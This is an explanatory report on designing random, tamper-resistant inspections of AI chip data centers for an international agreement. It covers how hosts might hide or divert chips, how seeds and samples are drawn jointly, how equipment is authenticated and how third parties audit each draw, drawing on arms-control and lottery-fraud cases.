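In December 2022, Elon Musk decided to empty a Twitter data center in Sacramento at short notice. Staff told him that one group of contractors would have to lift the floor panels with suction cups and another crawl underneath to disconnect the cables, according to the book excerpt that Gruber (2023) quotes. But Musk opened the floor with a pocket knife. Business Insider reports that the team moved over 700 racks in three days and had used every available truck in Sacramento by the end of the week. The haste left the servers unstable for two months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*.

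If the crews moving Twitter's racks worked around the clock, they moved about 10 racks an hour. At that rate, if each rack in an AI data center holds four servers with eight chips each, a host could remove 500 chips in a little over an hour and a half, 1,280 in four hours, and 3,840 in twelve. AI racks are heavier than Twitter's were and may have coolant lines to disconnect, but a host that planned ahead would have crews and trucks waiting.

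These figures apply to a host that wants to remove chips it never declared. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but holds 10,500. The host only has to get the extra 500 chips off the site before the inspectors arrive, even if the move damages them. Inspectors may still notice empty racks, loose cables or a sudden drop in the site's power use.

A host that is missing 500 declared chips has a harder job, because it has to take chips from another site, drive them over, install them and give them the right serial numbers. The best-known installation rate comes from Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. Fortune (2025) reports that it has 100,000 H100 chips and that xAI and Super Micro finished it in 122 days, or about 820 chips a day. At that rate, installing 500 chips would take about 15 hours, more than the 12 hours between the draw and the visit. But the 122 days covered the whole project,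 and a crew that only had to slide 63 servers into waiting racks would probably need much less time.

Dummy servers that don't work can fool inspectors who only read labels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that there were thousands of dummies in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that a company audit in August 2025 counted 2,107 servers where prosecutors say inspectors saw dummies. On the eve of a US Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera allegedly recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, while Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty. At five minutes a server, two people could relabel 63 servers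 in under three hours.

The cryptographic test that Avellar and Grunewald suggest would make relabeling useless, because borrowed chips could not pass for the missing ones. The host would then have to bring back the missing chips and get them running.

A host can stop a forbidden training run and delete its files within minutes, without trucking anything away, so even a very late warning helps it. Inspectors then have to rely on records that the host can't erase unnoticed, such as the memory snapshots in Shavit's scheme.

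### Make every trip look the same

The inspectorate can't hide a team from the host, but it can try to make its preparations look the same whichever site the draw selects. The host can approve the whole roster of inspectors once a year and give each one a visa valid for any date, so that it can't infer a coming visit from a visa application. UNMOVIC had a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries it could call on at short notice. A standing roster also gives the host time to research the inspectors and perhaps recruit one.

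Every team can also bring the same specialists and the same equipment, enough for the most demanding site. This wastes some seats and freight, but it lets the host examine one standard set of equipment thoroughly and then check that it hasn't changed. The host has reason to check for spying. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* reported, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that UN inspectors had helped US eavesdropping in Iraq.

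The arrival airport gives no clue to the site if every team lands in the same city. UNSCOM's teams assembled in Bahrain, flew to the same air base west of Baghdad and continued by bus, so their arrival in Iraq did not reveal which site they would visit. However, this makes the journey to distant sites longer, and the host can watch the road during it. Tucker describes teams taking roundabout routes to keep their Iraqi escorts guessing until the last moment. A roundabout route helps only if the confusion hinders the host more than the extra driving time helps it.

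If the country is too large for a single entry point, the inspectorate can send a decoy. Suppose a second team lands at the same time at one of the other three airports, chosen at random. A host that cheats at one of the 12 sites then has to clean up whenever either team lands nearby, which happens 9.6 times a year instead of 5.4. The decoy roughly doubles the inspectorate's travel costs. It has to be a full team with the usual equipment, or the host will learn to recognize it, and it shouldn't know it is the decoy until the other team has arrived.

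For little more money, the second team could inspect a different site. Simultaneous visits are particularly useful against borrowed chips. Suppose the host has diverted 500 chips from each of its 40 sites and keeps one batch of 500 spares on trucks, with labels for each site. If the inspectors read only labels and visit one site at a time, the host can use this batch to fill the gap at whichever site they visit. If they visit two sites at once, the host can fill only one gap, and a sample of 59 chips at the other site has a 95% chance of exposing the diversion. However, an annual quota of 18 visits then covers only nine dates, and the host can be less careful between them.

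Inspectors who live in the country don't need a flight for each visit. UNMOVIC's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, more than six a day, so the host saw vehicles leaving all the time. A resident staff would be expensive for 18 visits a year, and it would spend months relying on the host's telephones, landlords and drivers, through which the host could learn its plans.

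### Stop the trucks

New START required the host to restrict movements at a site within an hour of the inspectors naming it. Restricting movements at only the selected data center while the team was still hours away would reveal the selection. The inspectorate can avoid this by freezing movements at all 40 sites from the draw until the team arrives, so that no vehicle large enough to carry a server can enter or leave any of them. With 18 visits a year and a 12-hour freeze for each, every site would be closed to such vehicles for 216 hours, or 2.5% of the year, mostly at night. That seems reasonable. The total would be much higher if the inspectorate held a draw every day to hide the dates of its visits, because the freeze would then apply every night.

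The host's own guards would enforce the freeze, so the inspectorate needs a way to check it. Cameras at the gates and loading docks can record vehicles without showing the computer halls, and running them at every site all year avoids revealing where a team is going. UNMOVIC found that its cameras sometimes showed whether Iraq was preparing a site ahead of an inspection. But bright sunlight, dusty lenses and power cuts caused problems, and Iraq often avoided using equipment that a camera was watching. A host could likewise carry servers through a side door, so the cameras would have to cover every opening wide enough for a server.

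Footage from the night before a visit can also help reveal a leak. If trucks leave the selected site at 9 p.m., an hour after the draw, while the other 39 sites stay quiet, the host probably had a warning.

Once the team arrives, it should cover the exits before anyone discusses access. Phillips reports that satellite images several times showed Iraqi officials taking forbidden items out the back door as inspectors came in the front. UNSCOM used helicopters to watch the perimeter and typically told workers not to leave until the search was over. These precautions matter because a delay at the gate can help the host as much as a leak. In March 1996, Iraq kept inspectors out of a ministry building in Baghdad for 18 hours, and Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy chairman, conceded that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed. The team had camped outside and photographed everyone who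 entered or left, but it could not stop an incinerator from burning inside.

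## Draw the serial numbers after arrival

Once the inspectors are inside and have covered the exits, the selected serial numbers have to stay secret only until the inspectors reach the chips. That takes hours at most, and minutes if they organize it well. The host can therefore watch this draw and contribute to it.

Suppose a site declares 24,576 AI chips, the size of each of two clusters that Meta (2024) described. According to *Meta's H100 clusters*, each cluster has 3,072 eight-chip servers, and its 1,536 racks form eight equal pods. Suppose also that each pod has its own hall, and that the inspectorate wants a 95% chance of detecting a shortfall of 1%, or 246 chips. The formula that gave a sample of 59 chips for a 5% shortfall now gives 299.

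### The procedure

The team arrives at 8 a.m. with six pairs of inspectors, plus others who stay at the exits.

1. At 8:00 the host stops all maintenance and sends its staff out of the halls, except for escorts. No server, crate or cart leaves a hall until an inspector has looked inside.
2. At 8:15 both sides confirm that the list has the root the host published before the visit, and that it has 24,576 entries. Each entry gives a serial number and the slot that holds the chip.
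3. At 8:25 the host signs a list of chips that have failed or are away for repair, and states where each one is.
4. At 8:35 the two sides generate the seed.
5. At 8:36 each side computes the sample on its own computer, and they compare results.
6. The host opens the selected entries. If it has kept the list sealed, the proofs for 299 entries take about 144 kilobytes.
7. The inspectors seal the racks that hold the selected chips, then open the servers one by one and check each chip.
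8. For every chip, they record the slot, the time, the identifiers they read and the result. Both sides sign the record before the team leaves.

Each entry has to include the chip's slot. Otherwise, a host might wait for the draw, print labels with the 299 selected serial numbers, and lead the inspectors to a few racks prepared for display. If the frozen list already includes the slots, the host has to put a fake in the right one of 24,576 slots before knowing which will be inspected. Hosts should have the data to list slots, since Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support note for technicians, explains how to trace a chip's serial number to its slot from the server's logs.

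Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator submit a rack map, an inventory and the names of its representatives before an inspection. If the inspectorate requested these documents only from the selected site, it would reveal its selection, so every site should keep them on file and up to date.

Baker points out that a host could hide undeclared chips during the inspection by moving them within the building to an area where inspectors won't look again. He suggests that inspectors watch the exits of individual rooms as well as those of the building.

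### Where the seed comes from

The inspectors could choose the chips themselves. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed a plan for verifying nuclear warheads in which the host prepares several objects and instruments, and the inspector then picks which to combine. They considered this delayed choice one of the most important parts of the plan, because the host has to prepare everything honestly without knowing what the inspector will pick. Delaying the choice of chips has the same effect, whether or not the choice is random.

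But letting inspectors choose the chips freely revives the host's fear of espionage. If one hall serves the host's military, inspectors could pick all 299 chips from different servers there and open 299 of the hall's 384 servers. With a random sample, they would open about 36. The host may also find the inspectors' choices easier to predict than a random draw.

A joint draw avoids both problems and takes only minutes when both sides are in the same room, whether they roll dice or use commit and reveal. Withholding does little harm, since a single redraw lowers the chance of detection only from 95% to 90%. The main weakness is that other countries have to trust what the two sides report. Marleau and colleagues note that third parties may want confirmation that the inspector and the host are not colluding to fake the results.

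A beacon pulse helps with this because anyone can look up the number. It also takes only a minute or so. However, a host that learned the number from a corrupt beacon operator the day before could have filled the three or so gaps in the sample.

Using both methods seems best for this draw. The seed would be the hash of the host's number, the inspectorate's number and the number from a drand round that the two sides named before they opened their commitments. If the building has no network connection, a colleague outside can read the drand number over the phone, and anyone can check it later.

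### Drawing 299 chips

The program hashes each position on the list to get a ticket, then selects the 299 positions with the lowest tickets. Because it hashes positions rather than serial numbers, the draw also works on a sealed list.

The following example draws from ten chips, in positions 0 to 9, using the made-up seed 1. Each chip's ticket is the SHA-256 hash of the seed followed by the chip's position, so the ticket for position 3 is the hash of the characters "13".

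| Rank | Position | Characters hashed | Ticket begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 3fdba35f |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | 4523540f |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 4a44dc15 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 4ec9599f |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 4fc82b26 |

A sample of three would consist of positions 3, 7 and 0, with position 8 as the first reserve. The real draw would use a 256-bit seed and write every position with five digits. About 96 of the 24,576 tickets should begin with any given pair of characters, so the 299 lowest would mostly begin with 00, 01 or 02, and a few would begin with 03. A laptop can compute all the tickets in a fraction of a second.

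On average, the 299 chips would be in about 287 different servers. The inspectors have to open those servers anyway, so they could also check the other seven chips in each. If the host had taken single chips from 246 different servers, the extra checks would make detection almost certain. If it had removed 31 whole servers, which is easier, the chance of detection would still be about 95%.

The statement that sets the rule should also specify what happens if one chip is missing without explanation, since an honest site may have made a clerical error. A common statistical standard allows one failure in a sample of 473, so the inspectors could check the next 174 chips in the ranking, bringing the total to 473, and accept the site if all of them are present. However, a host with a 1% shortfall would then escape detection 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. To keep the 95% chance of detection, the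 inspectors would have to start with a larger sample.

### Is it the right chip?

NVIDIA (2023) lists several places to find the serial number of one of its chips. The number is on a bar code label on the hardware. The nvidia-smi program, run from the server's operating system, can also report it, and so can the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages the server.

Reading the label means shutting down the server, sliding it out of the rack and perhaps removing a cooling plate. The host will want time to save its work first. Many training runs need all their chips at once, so shutting down even one server can interrupt work on thousands of chips. Baker's rough cost estimate assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. On that assumption, the site would lose the equivalent of more than a full day of its computing to a sample of 299 chips.

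Reading serial numbers through software is much quicker, but the host controls the software. According to NVIDIA's manual, nvidia-smi can look up a chip by its serial number, by a second unique identifier or by its address inside the server. A host could write a short program that prints the same output on a server with no chips in it. Software readings are therefore useful for finding a chip but do not prove that it is there. Some devices show "N/A" for information they don't support, according to the manual, and the rule should not count that as a match.

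Labels are little better as evidence, because a host can move a sticker to another chip or to a dummy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants in the Super Micro case staged some of the same dummy servers for both the company's audit and the government inspection. If inspectors take close-up photographs of each item, including its scratches and screws, they may notice when it reappears with a new serial number. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checking the stickers for tampering and testing whether the equipment works.

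The best evidence comes from a cryptographic test of the running chip. The inspector's device sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside, and the device checks the signature against the public key for that serial number. The frozen list should include these public keys so that the host can't assign a key to a serial number afterward.

The host could still pass the random number over the network to the real chip, which might be in another country, and return its response in well under a second. To prevent this, the inspectors should disconnect the server from everything except their own device and make sure it has no hidden radio link. The host could also have extracted the chip's key. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, but that most such attacks cause damage that would be nearly impossible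 to hide from a later physical inspection. The inspectors therefore have to examine the chip physically as well as check its response.

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, which includes checking activity logs, 12 inspectors would need six or seven working days to check 299 chips. They should confirm the identity of all 299 on the first day and keep the opened servers under seal while they do the slower checks.

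### Failed chips and chips away for repair

Some drawn chips will be absent for legitimate reasons, though probably not many. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data center chips in which about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, the example site would replace about 111 chips a year. If each failed chip is away for four weeks, eight or nine are away at any time, and a sample of 299 would include one of them in only about one inspection in ten. More heavily used chips may fail more often, but even at ten times that rate, each sample would include only about one absent chip on average.

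A host with 246 missing chips can expect about three of them to be in the sample, and its easiest defense is to claim that those three are away for repair. If the host may then choose substitutes, it will choose chips that are present, and the inspectors will never discover that any are missing. Taking the substitutes from the ranking doesn't help much, because about 99% of the remaining chips are present, so the host can replace a few missing chips with little risk of drawing another.

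The next table shows how quickly excuses weaken the inspection when the shortfall is 1%. The inspectors replace each excused chip with the next one in the ranking.

| Missing chips the host can excuse without proof | Chance of exposing the shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 5 | 9% |

Both sides should therefore agree on a replacement rule before the draw. It could work as follows:

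1. A drawn chip stays in the sample, whatever its condition.
2. If the chip is on the list of absences that the host signed before the draw, the host has 48 hours to produce it, working or broken. In the meantime the inspectors check the next chip in the ranking as an addition.
3. If the host doesn't produce the chip in time, the chip counts as missing.
4. If a drawn chip is neither in its slot nor on the list of absences, it counts as missing immediately.

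In the example with ten chips, suppose the chip in position 7 is away for repair. The inspectors check position 8 as well, but the result for position 7 stays open until they have seen that chip. If they crossed out position 7 instead, the host would have removed it from the sample.

The 48 hours come from a proposal by Avellar and Grunewald for checking chips without a visit. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would help show that the chip was already in the country. They suggest lending the owner a replacement, which could also make an inspection less disruptive. Shavit would let a security-conscious host send chips to a neutral site after removing storage devices that hold sensitive data.

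A host could try to list all 246 missing chips as absent and retrieve only the few that come up in the draw, so the inspectors should check the absent chips separately. If there are eight or nine, they can ask to see all of them. If there are 246, the number is suspicious, and the inspectors can draw a second sample from that list and visit the stated locations the same day, which requires access to repair shops and warehouses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, proposes random checks of this kind, covering a chip's location and ownership from manufacture to destruction.

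If a host could scrap broken chips whenever it liked, it could account for any missing chip by claiming to have shredded it. Baker suggests requiring hosts to store broken chips for a period before destroying them, and having inspectors present when they do. A site that replaces about two chips a week would need very little space to keep the broken ones until the next inspection.

### Releasing the sample in batches

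Six pairs of inspectors, each taking ten minutes per server, would need about eight hours to open 287 servers. A host that sees the whole sample at 8:36 a.m. would have most of the day to hide that about three of the sampled chips are missing. It could bring them back from a nearby building or, if the inspectors read only labels, substitute chips the inspectors have already checked.

Sealing the racks first reduces this time. The 299 chips are in about 273 racks, so each pair has 45 or 46 doors to seal, which takes about three quarters of an hour at a minute a door.

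Releasing the sample in batches further shortens the time between the draw and the last seal. If the draw released 30 chips at a time, each pair would have five doors to seal, and the last seal would be on within about five minutes. The pairs would then spend about 50 minutes checking those chips before the next batch was released. Ten batches would make up the sample. This also helps the host, which would have to shut down only about 30 servers at a time.

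If each hall is a separate batch, the host can hide missing chips by moving servers between halls during the inspection. Suppose that all 246 missing chips belong in hall 8, and that the inspectors read only labels and go through the halls in order. When they have finished hall 1, the host moves 31 servers from there to hall 8 and changes their labels. Hall 8 has no gaps by the time the inspectors reach it, so keeping that part of the sample secret doesn't help them.

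Every batch should therefore come from the whole site, including halls and chips that the inspectors have already checked. Even if the host moves chips between batches, 24,330 chips can't fill 24,576 slots. Each batch of 30 has a 26% chance of including an empty slot or a dummy, and ten batches together have a 95% chance. The inspectors have to walk further, since each batch is spread over all eight halls.

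Each batch also needs its own seed. If one seed determined all of them, the host could compute the tenth batch as soon as it saw the first. The program can hash the two sides' numbers together with a new drand round for each batch, and the statement can list the ten rounds, 55 minutes apart, before the inspection starts. The inspectorate could instead rank the whole list with a secret key and announce one batch at a time, but a corrupt inspector could then leak the rest of the sample to the host.

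### Whose equipment?

Each side runs the draw with its own program on its own laptop, and the two sides then compare results, so they don't need a computer that both trust.

The device that queries the chips is a harder problem. The inspectors have to connect it to the host's servers, and the host will worry that it copies data. If the host examines the device, the inspectors will worry that the host has tampered with it.

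Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with radiation detectors. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a 2012 Los Alamos National Laboratory presentation by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, sums it up as "Who gets it last?" Each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment, and they can't both be. The presentation's solution is for the two sides to design the device together and build several identical copies, which the host examines. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and another to take home, where they can dismantle it. Any remaining copies stay under joint seal as spares.

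Suppose the host secretly alters two of five copies. The chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a good one is 2/5 × 3/4, or 30%. The chance is also 30% with three altered copies, and lower with any other number. If the host alters all five, the inspectors are certain to take home an altered copy. The host therefore runs a considerable risk of exposure for at most a 30% chance of success. If the inspectors take two copies home, the host's best chance falls to 20%.

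This works only if neither copy changes after the selection. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, an earlier Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, warns that people often treat random selection as a panacea, when it only "changes the problem". The inspectors gain time and privacy to examine their copy, but they have to keep track of both copies from the moment of selection. This is harder when the copy in use is large and stays in a host facility far from the border. The paper recommends building equipment from small modules, which are easier to ship and cheaper to duplicate, but not so small that they are easy to lose track of.

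New START shows how much access to inspection equipment a host may demand. Inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). The host stored the equipment between uses and could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination with inspectors present. Vavrek and colleagues point out that hashing a device's source code would not reveal every change, because a host could leave the code unchanged but make it load a different software library.

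They propose testing the device with a secret series of random inputs before the host gets it, then repeating the series afterward and comparing the outputs. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, this exposed two kinds of tampering. They also vary the device's clock during the test, because one design they consider alters the measurements only during the hours of the planned inspection.

A chip reader would be easier to test than a radiation detector, because its outputs have no random noise. A tampered reader might accept any answer for the 246 missing serial numbers and work correctly for all the others. To check for this, the inspectors can give it a false answer for every number on the list, at many different clock settings, and see whether it accepts any of them. They have to do this after the host has handled the reader for the last time. But no test can cover everything that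 might trigger hidden code, and Vavrek and colleagues say it is still an open problem to confirm that inspection equipment is sound.

The Los Alamos warning applies to the drawn chips too. If the inspectors send some of them to a neutral site for closer examination, a driver or technician could swap one on the way, because a single chip is small enough to hide in a coat pocket. It is safer to send the whole server under both sides' seals, with an inspector in the truck.

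## Check the draw afterward

By the time the inspectors leave, the inspectorate and the host have each checked the draw. A third state that has given up its own large training runs has only the transcript they hand over, so its auditor should be able to repeat the whole draw without help from either side. NIST points out that if nobody can forge the transcript, people who took no part can later confirm that the random number was fresh when the parties used it.

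### What the transcript contains

For the visit to site 7 in the earlier example, the transcript would contain:

- the statement that fixed the draw's number, the rule, the beacon round and the fallback, with a hash of the program
- the root of the host's list and the number of entries, with the host's signature
- the signed hashes of the inspectorate's key and the host's random value
- timestamp receipts for everything the two sides published before the draw
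- the beacon number and its signature
- the key and the host's value, now open
- the result, with the intermediate values of the calculation
- the list entry for site 7, with its Merkle proof
- the inspection record that both sides signed at the site

For a draw of chips, the transcript must also include the host's list of absent chips and, for each of the 299 chips in the sample, the slot, time, identifiers and result. Apart from photographs, all of this should fit in about a megabyte. The two sides should hand over the original files, because a retyped or reformatted copy will have a different hash.

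### Five checks

The auditor should check the steps of the draw in the order they happened, because every later calculation will still come out right even if the inspectorate picked its key after seeing the beacon number.

The auditor first checks that the commitments are older than the random number. In the example, the host published its root by 9 a.m. on Monday and the inspectorate published its hash by 10 a.m., ten hours before drand's number. If a commitment's receipt is dated after 8 p.m., someone may have seen the number and then chosen a list or a key to suit it, but a wrong clock or a confused time zone would look the same. For example, a receipt stamped 21:00 Beijing time looks an hour late for a draw at 20:00 UTC, but it was issued at 13:00 UTC, seven hours before the draw. NIST's pulses give the time in UTC for this reason. If one timestamp server disagrees with two others, its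 clock is probably wrong. If all three show a late commitment, the auditor can't tell whether the cause was an innocent delay or cheating, and has to reject the draw. It is better for the servers to refuse late commitments on the day, because rejecting a draw afterward may give the side that was late a second chance.

Next, the auditor hashes the declared list and compares the result with the published root. A mismatch could mean that the host swapped an entry after learning the selection, but it could also come from a stray space or a spreadsheet program that turned 0123 into 123. If restoring the zeros gives the published root, the missing zeros were the only problem, because nobody could practically construct a different list with that root. If no harmless repair works, the host has to produce the original file. The agreement should treat failure to produce it like a refusal to open a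 commitment.

The auditor then checks the random inputs. The beacon's signature must be valid under the public key in the statement, the round must be the one named there, and the opened values must match their hashes. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) has each participant sign the commitment together with an identifier for the draw, so the opened value doesn't have to be signed separately.

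If the draw used the wrong round, someone may have chosen that round for its number, but a clock that is three seconds off also leads to the wrong quicknet round. The auditor can compute the selection from the correct round, and if the inspectors went somewhere else, their visit doesn't count as random, whatever the cause. If a key doesn't match its hash, the inspectorate may have switched keys, or the team leader may just have handed over the key for another visit. The auditor can check the key against the hashes for the other visits. Nobody can check how the beacon generated its number.

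With the inputs confirmed, the auditor runs the rule on its own program. It should get a first byte of 206, a remainder of 6 and site 7. A different answer could mean that someone typed in the site they wanted, or it could come from an honest bug like the one that spoiled the US visa lottery for 2012. For example, a program that numbers the sites from 0 would give site 6. Differences between software versions, which worried *vVote*'s designers, could also change the answer. Comparing the intermediate values shows where the two calculations diverge. If both give 206 and 6 but different sites, the numbering is at fault.

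Finally, the auditor compares the selection with what the inspectors did. Each of the 299 serial numbers should appear in the record once, and any extra chip should be the next in the ranking. A wrong serial number could mean that the inspectors skipped a chip, accepted a substitute, or wrote B for 8. A photograph of the label and the chip's signed response will usually show which happened. The auditor also checks the recorded times, since two inspectors who recorded twelve servers in ten minutes can't have opened them all.

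Cryptography helps least with this last comparison, because most of the evidence is a record signed by the two sides. If they colluded, they could sign a record of a visit that never happened. A third state that worries about this needs its own observer on the team, or at least the footage from the site's gates.

### Draws that nobody sees

A transcript can pass all five checks and still mislead, because it covers only one draw. Princeton CITP pointed out in 2016 that even publishing a lottery's code can't show whether the announced result came from a single fair run or was picked from many runs. *Distributed Random Process for a Large-Scale Peer-to-Peer Lottery* (2017) makes the same point about drawing paper tickets from an urn without an audience.

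Suppose an inspectorate wants to visit a particular site out of 40. It prepares ten complete draws, each with its own key, and publishes only the transcript it likes best. The chance that at least one of the ten selects the site is 1 − (39/40)^10, or about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single draw. With 100 draws, the chance is 92%. Two draws are nearly always enough to spare a site, since the chance that both select it is 1 in 1,600.

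Bulgaria's courts assign cases to judges using random-allocation software, and the European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2015) describes the risk that someone repeats the allocation until the desired judge comes up. In 2014 the country's Supreme Judicial Council had the courts' systems notify it automatically of every allocation. That November, it turned out that the council had received no notification for the insolvency case of Corporate Commercial Bank. The Sofia City Court blamed its internet connection, but according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, the council found no evidence for this.

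The notifications made checking easier but do not appear to have made the system more secure, according to the European Commission's *On Progress in Bulgaria under the Co-operation and Verification Mechanism* (2015). The council had not followed up on weaknesses found in a March 2013 audit, and outsiders had to raise the new problems. A later, centralized system also had flaws. The Sofia City Prosecutor's Office (2020) opened an investigation after auditors found that a user with access to one court could allocate cases in another.

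### Number every draw

An agreement can prevent hidden draws by numbering every draw in advance, from 1 to 18 if there are 18 visits a year, and recognizing a visit only if its commitments appear under that number in a public log. An inspectorate could not try draw 5 ten times, because that would require ten entries and the log would accept only one. At the end of the year, the auditor should find an outcome for every number, whether a visit, a refusal by the host or a cancellation. A number without an outcome should count as a breach, even if someone blames a bad internet connection.

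The log has to be append-only, meaning its keeper can add entries but can't change or delete old ones unnoticed. A Merkle tree makes this easy to check. Suppose the log has four entries and the root R = hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D)). When the keeper adds entries E and F, the new root is hash(R, hash(E, F)). An observer who saved R needs only hash(E, F) to confirm that the new log still contains the old one. If the keeper had removed B, the new root would not match hash(R, hash(E, F)). Web browsers rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

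A dishonest keeper could still show different logs to different states. Each version would pass the test, so the observers have to compare their roots. The inspectorate, the host and several other states could each keep a copy of the log and publish a signed root every day.

The keys can also be linked. *Verifiable Random Selection* (Thomson 2023) has the organizer publish a one-time code before the randomness exists and the next code afterward. An inspectorate could make each key the hash of the next. In January it would pick a secret, hash it 18 times and publish the final value. The key for draw 1 hashes to that value, the key for draw 2 hashes to key 1, and so on. Anyone who has key 6 can compute keys 1 to 5, so an inspectorate that quietly drops draw 5 can't hide its result once it has published key 6. But a thief who steals the original secret can learn every site for the year as the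 beacon numbers appear, a risk that separate keys avoid.

### Cancelled and postponed visits

An inspectorate may also cancel visits it dislikes. Suppose it can cancel three visits a year without proof and draw a replacement each time. If it wants to inspect a particular site, the three extra draws raise its chance of doing so that year only from 37% to 41%. Cancellations help far more if it wants to spare a site, because they can raise the chance of missing that site all year from 63% to 99.8%. A third state that suspects collusion should therefore look closely at cancellations.

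The agreement could include rules like these:

1. The inspectorate may postpone a visit only for a reason on an agreed list, such as a closed airport. It logs the postponement the same day.
2. A postponed visit keeps its number, its key and its site, and the inspectorate carries it out within 30 days.
3. If the inspectorate misses that deadline, it opens the key, so that everyone can see which site it dropped. It loses the visit and gets no replacement.
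4. If the host blocks a visit, both sides log their accounts and the visit remains due.

The evidence for a postponement can reveal the site, since a report of a storm at one airport points to the data centers nearby. So the inspectorate should log only a salted hash of the evidence, then reveal the evidence and the salt when it reveals the key.

Under these rules, an inspectorate can still spare a site, but it loses one of its 18 visits and publicly identifies the site. Other states can then ask why, or press for a challenge inspection there. Even an honest postponement is risky, because it gives a corrupt inspector up to 30 days to warn the host instead of 12 hours. Linked keys make postponement harder still. If visit 5 is postponed, the inspectorate can't open key 6 until it has carried out visit 5, or the host could compute where the team is going.

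### Checking a confidential draw

Hosts may not want third states to have the addresses of their data centers or the serial numbers of their chips. The solution that needs the least computing, almost none, is selective opening, in which the host opens only the entries the draw selected. But the disclosures accumulate. With 18 random visits a year to 40 sites, third states would learn about 15 addresses in the first year and about 30 by the end of the third.

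The host can avoid this by putting each address in an inner layer, as in the scheme for North Korea, and opening only the site's number. The auditor can then confirm that the rule selected entry 7, but not that the inspectors went to the right address. In either version, the auditor can't check the unopened entries for duplicates.

Another option is to let a few trusted auditors see everything in a room where they can't make copies, then publish a signed verdict. They should compute the root themselves and include it in the verdict, so that others know they saw the list the host had committed to. They can run all five checks, photographs included. They need salaries and security clearances. Each additional auditor makes a leak more likely, but third states will want auditors of their own, and ten states may not agree on just two people.

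A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a trusted person. After the visit, the host has both the list and the inspectorate's key, so it can prove on its own that the list, the key and the beacon number lead to the committed site under the published rule. If the draw is weighted, the proof has to cover a lot. In NIST's outline for selecting officials for audit, it must show that each official's private data are of the permitted kind, that the risk scores follow from the data and add up to 1, that the running totals are correct, and that no name appears twice.

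A zero-knowledge proof for a draw from 40 sites needs little computation, but checking 24,576 chips for duplicates involves about 600 times as many entries. The software is probably the bigger problem, because few people can review it and a bug could let a false proof pass. The proof also can't show that anyone visited the site. For now, trusted auditors seem more practical for confidential site draws, and a zero-knowledge proof could later reduce how much they need to see.

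### The 1969 draft lottery

On December 1, 1969, US officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl on live television. Each contained a date, and the military would call up men in the order their birthdays were drawn. If the draw had been fair, the average position for each month would have been close to 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) reproduces the averages from Stephen Fienberg's analysis, which were 201.2 for January and 121.5 for December. Dates in the first half of the year averaged about 206 and dates in the second half about 161. A fair draw would produce a gap that large only about once in 25,000 draws.

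The cause was how officials had loaded the capsules the weekend before. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reports that they put January's capsules in a box, pushed February's in among them, and added each later month the same way. This mixed January's capsules with the others 11 times and December's only once. An officer shook the box and carried it up and down three flights of stairs. Officials then poured the capsules into the bowl without stirring them, and most people drew from the top.

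The draw looked fair to viewers because the mistake had been made earlier, during loading. A magazine editor had watched the loading, but a witness has to know what to look for. Publishing a transcript with the loading procedure before the draw would have given statisticians a chance to object. They could have cited the 1940 draft lottery, in which officials poured in 9,000 numbers in lots of about a hundred, and none of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The chance of this in a fair draw was less than 1 in 10^41. Fienberg writes that the officials in charge of the later lottery did not learn from the 1940 one.

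The lottery produced 366 results, enough for the bias to show quickly. By December 13, a White House aide had described it in a memo to Henry Kissinger. A site draw gives the auditor only one result, and the statistician John Tukey, who advised on fixing the lottery, wrote that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result." The auditor therefore has to examine the process. For the 1970 lottery, officials used tables of random numbers to decide the order in which they loaded the capsules. They tested the mixing with black and white capsules and turned the drums for an hour before the draw. If an inspection agreement uses a physical draw, the transcript should include the same kind of evidence, starting with the loading.

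### Hot Lotto

Eddie Tipton, who committed the Hot Lotto fraud, was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and had built and programmed some of its drawing computers. According to Security Affairs' *security director hacked lottery*, a software library found on one of the computers differed from the legitimate version in one portion of its code. This code switched to a generator with predictable output on three days of the year, if they fell on certain weekdays and the draw took place after a certain time of day. *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) points out that the change was made after the machine had passed a security audit.

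During a second audit on an ordinary day, auditors could have run the machine for hours and seen nothing wrong. Testing it at many clock settings, as Vavrek and colleagues suggest, would have been more likely to reveal the problem. So would comparing the whole disk, libraries included, with the audited version just before each draw. A separate computer would have to read the disk, since altered software can report a false hash.

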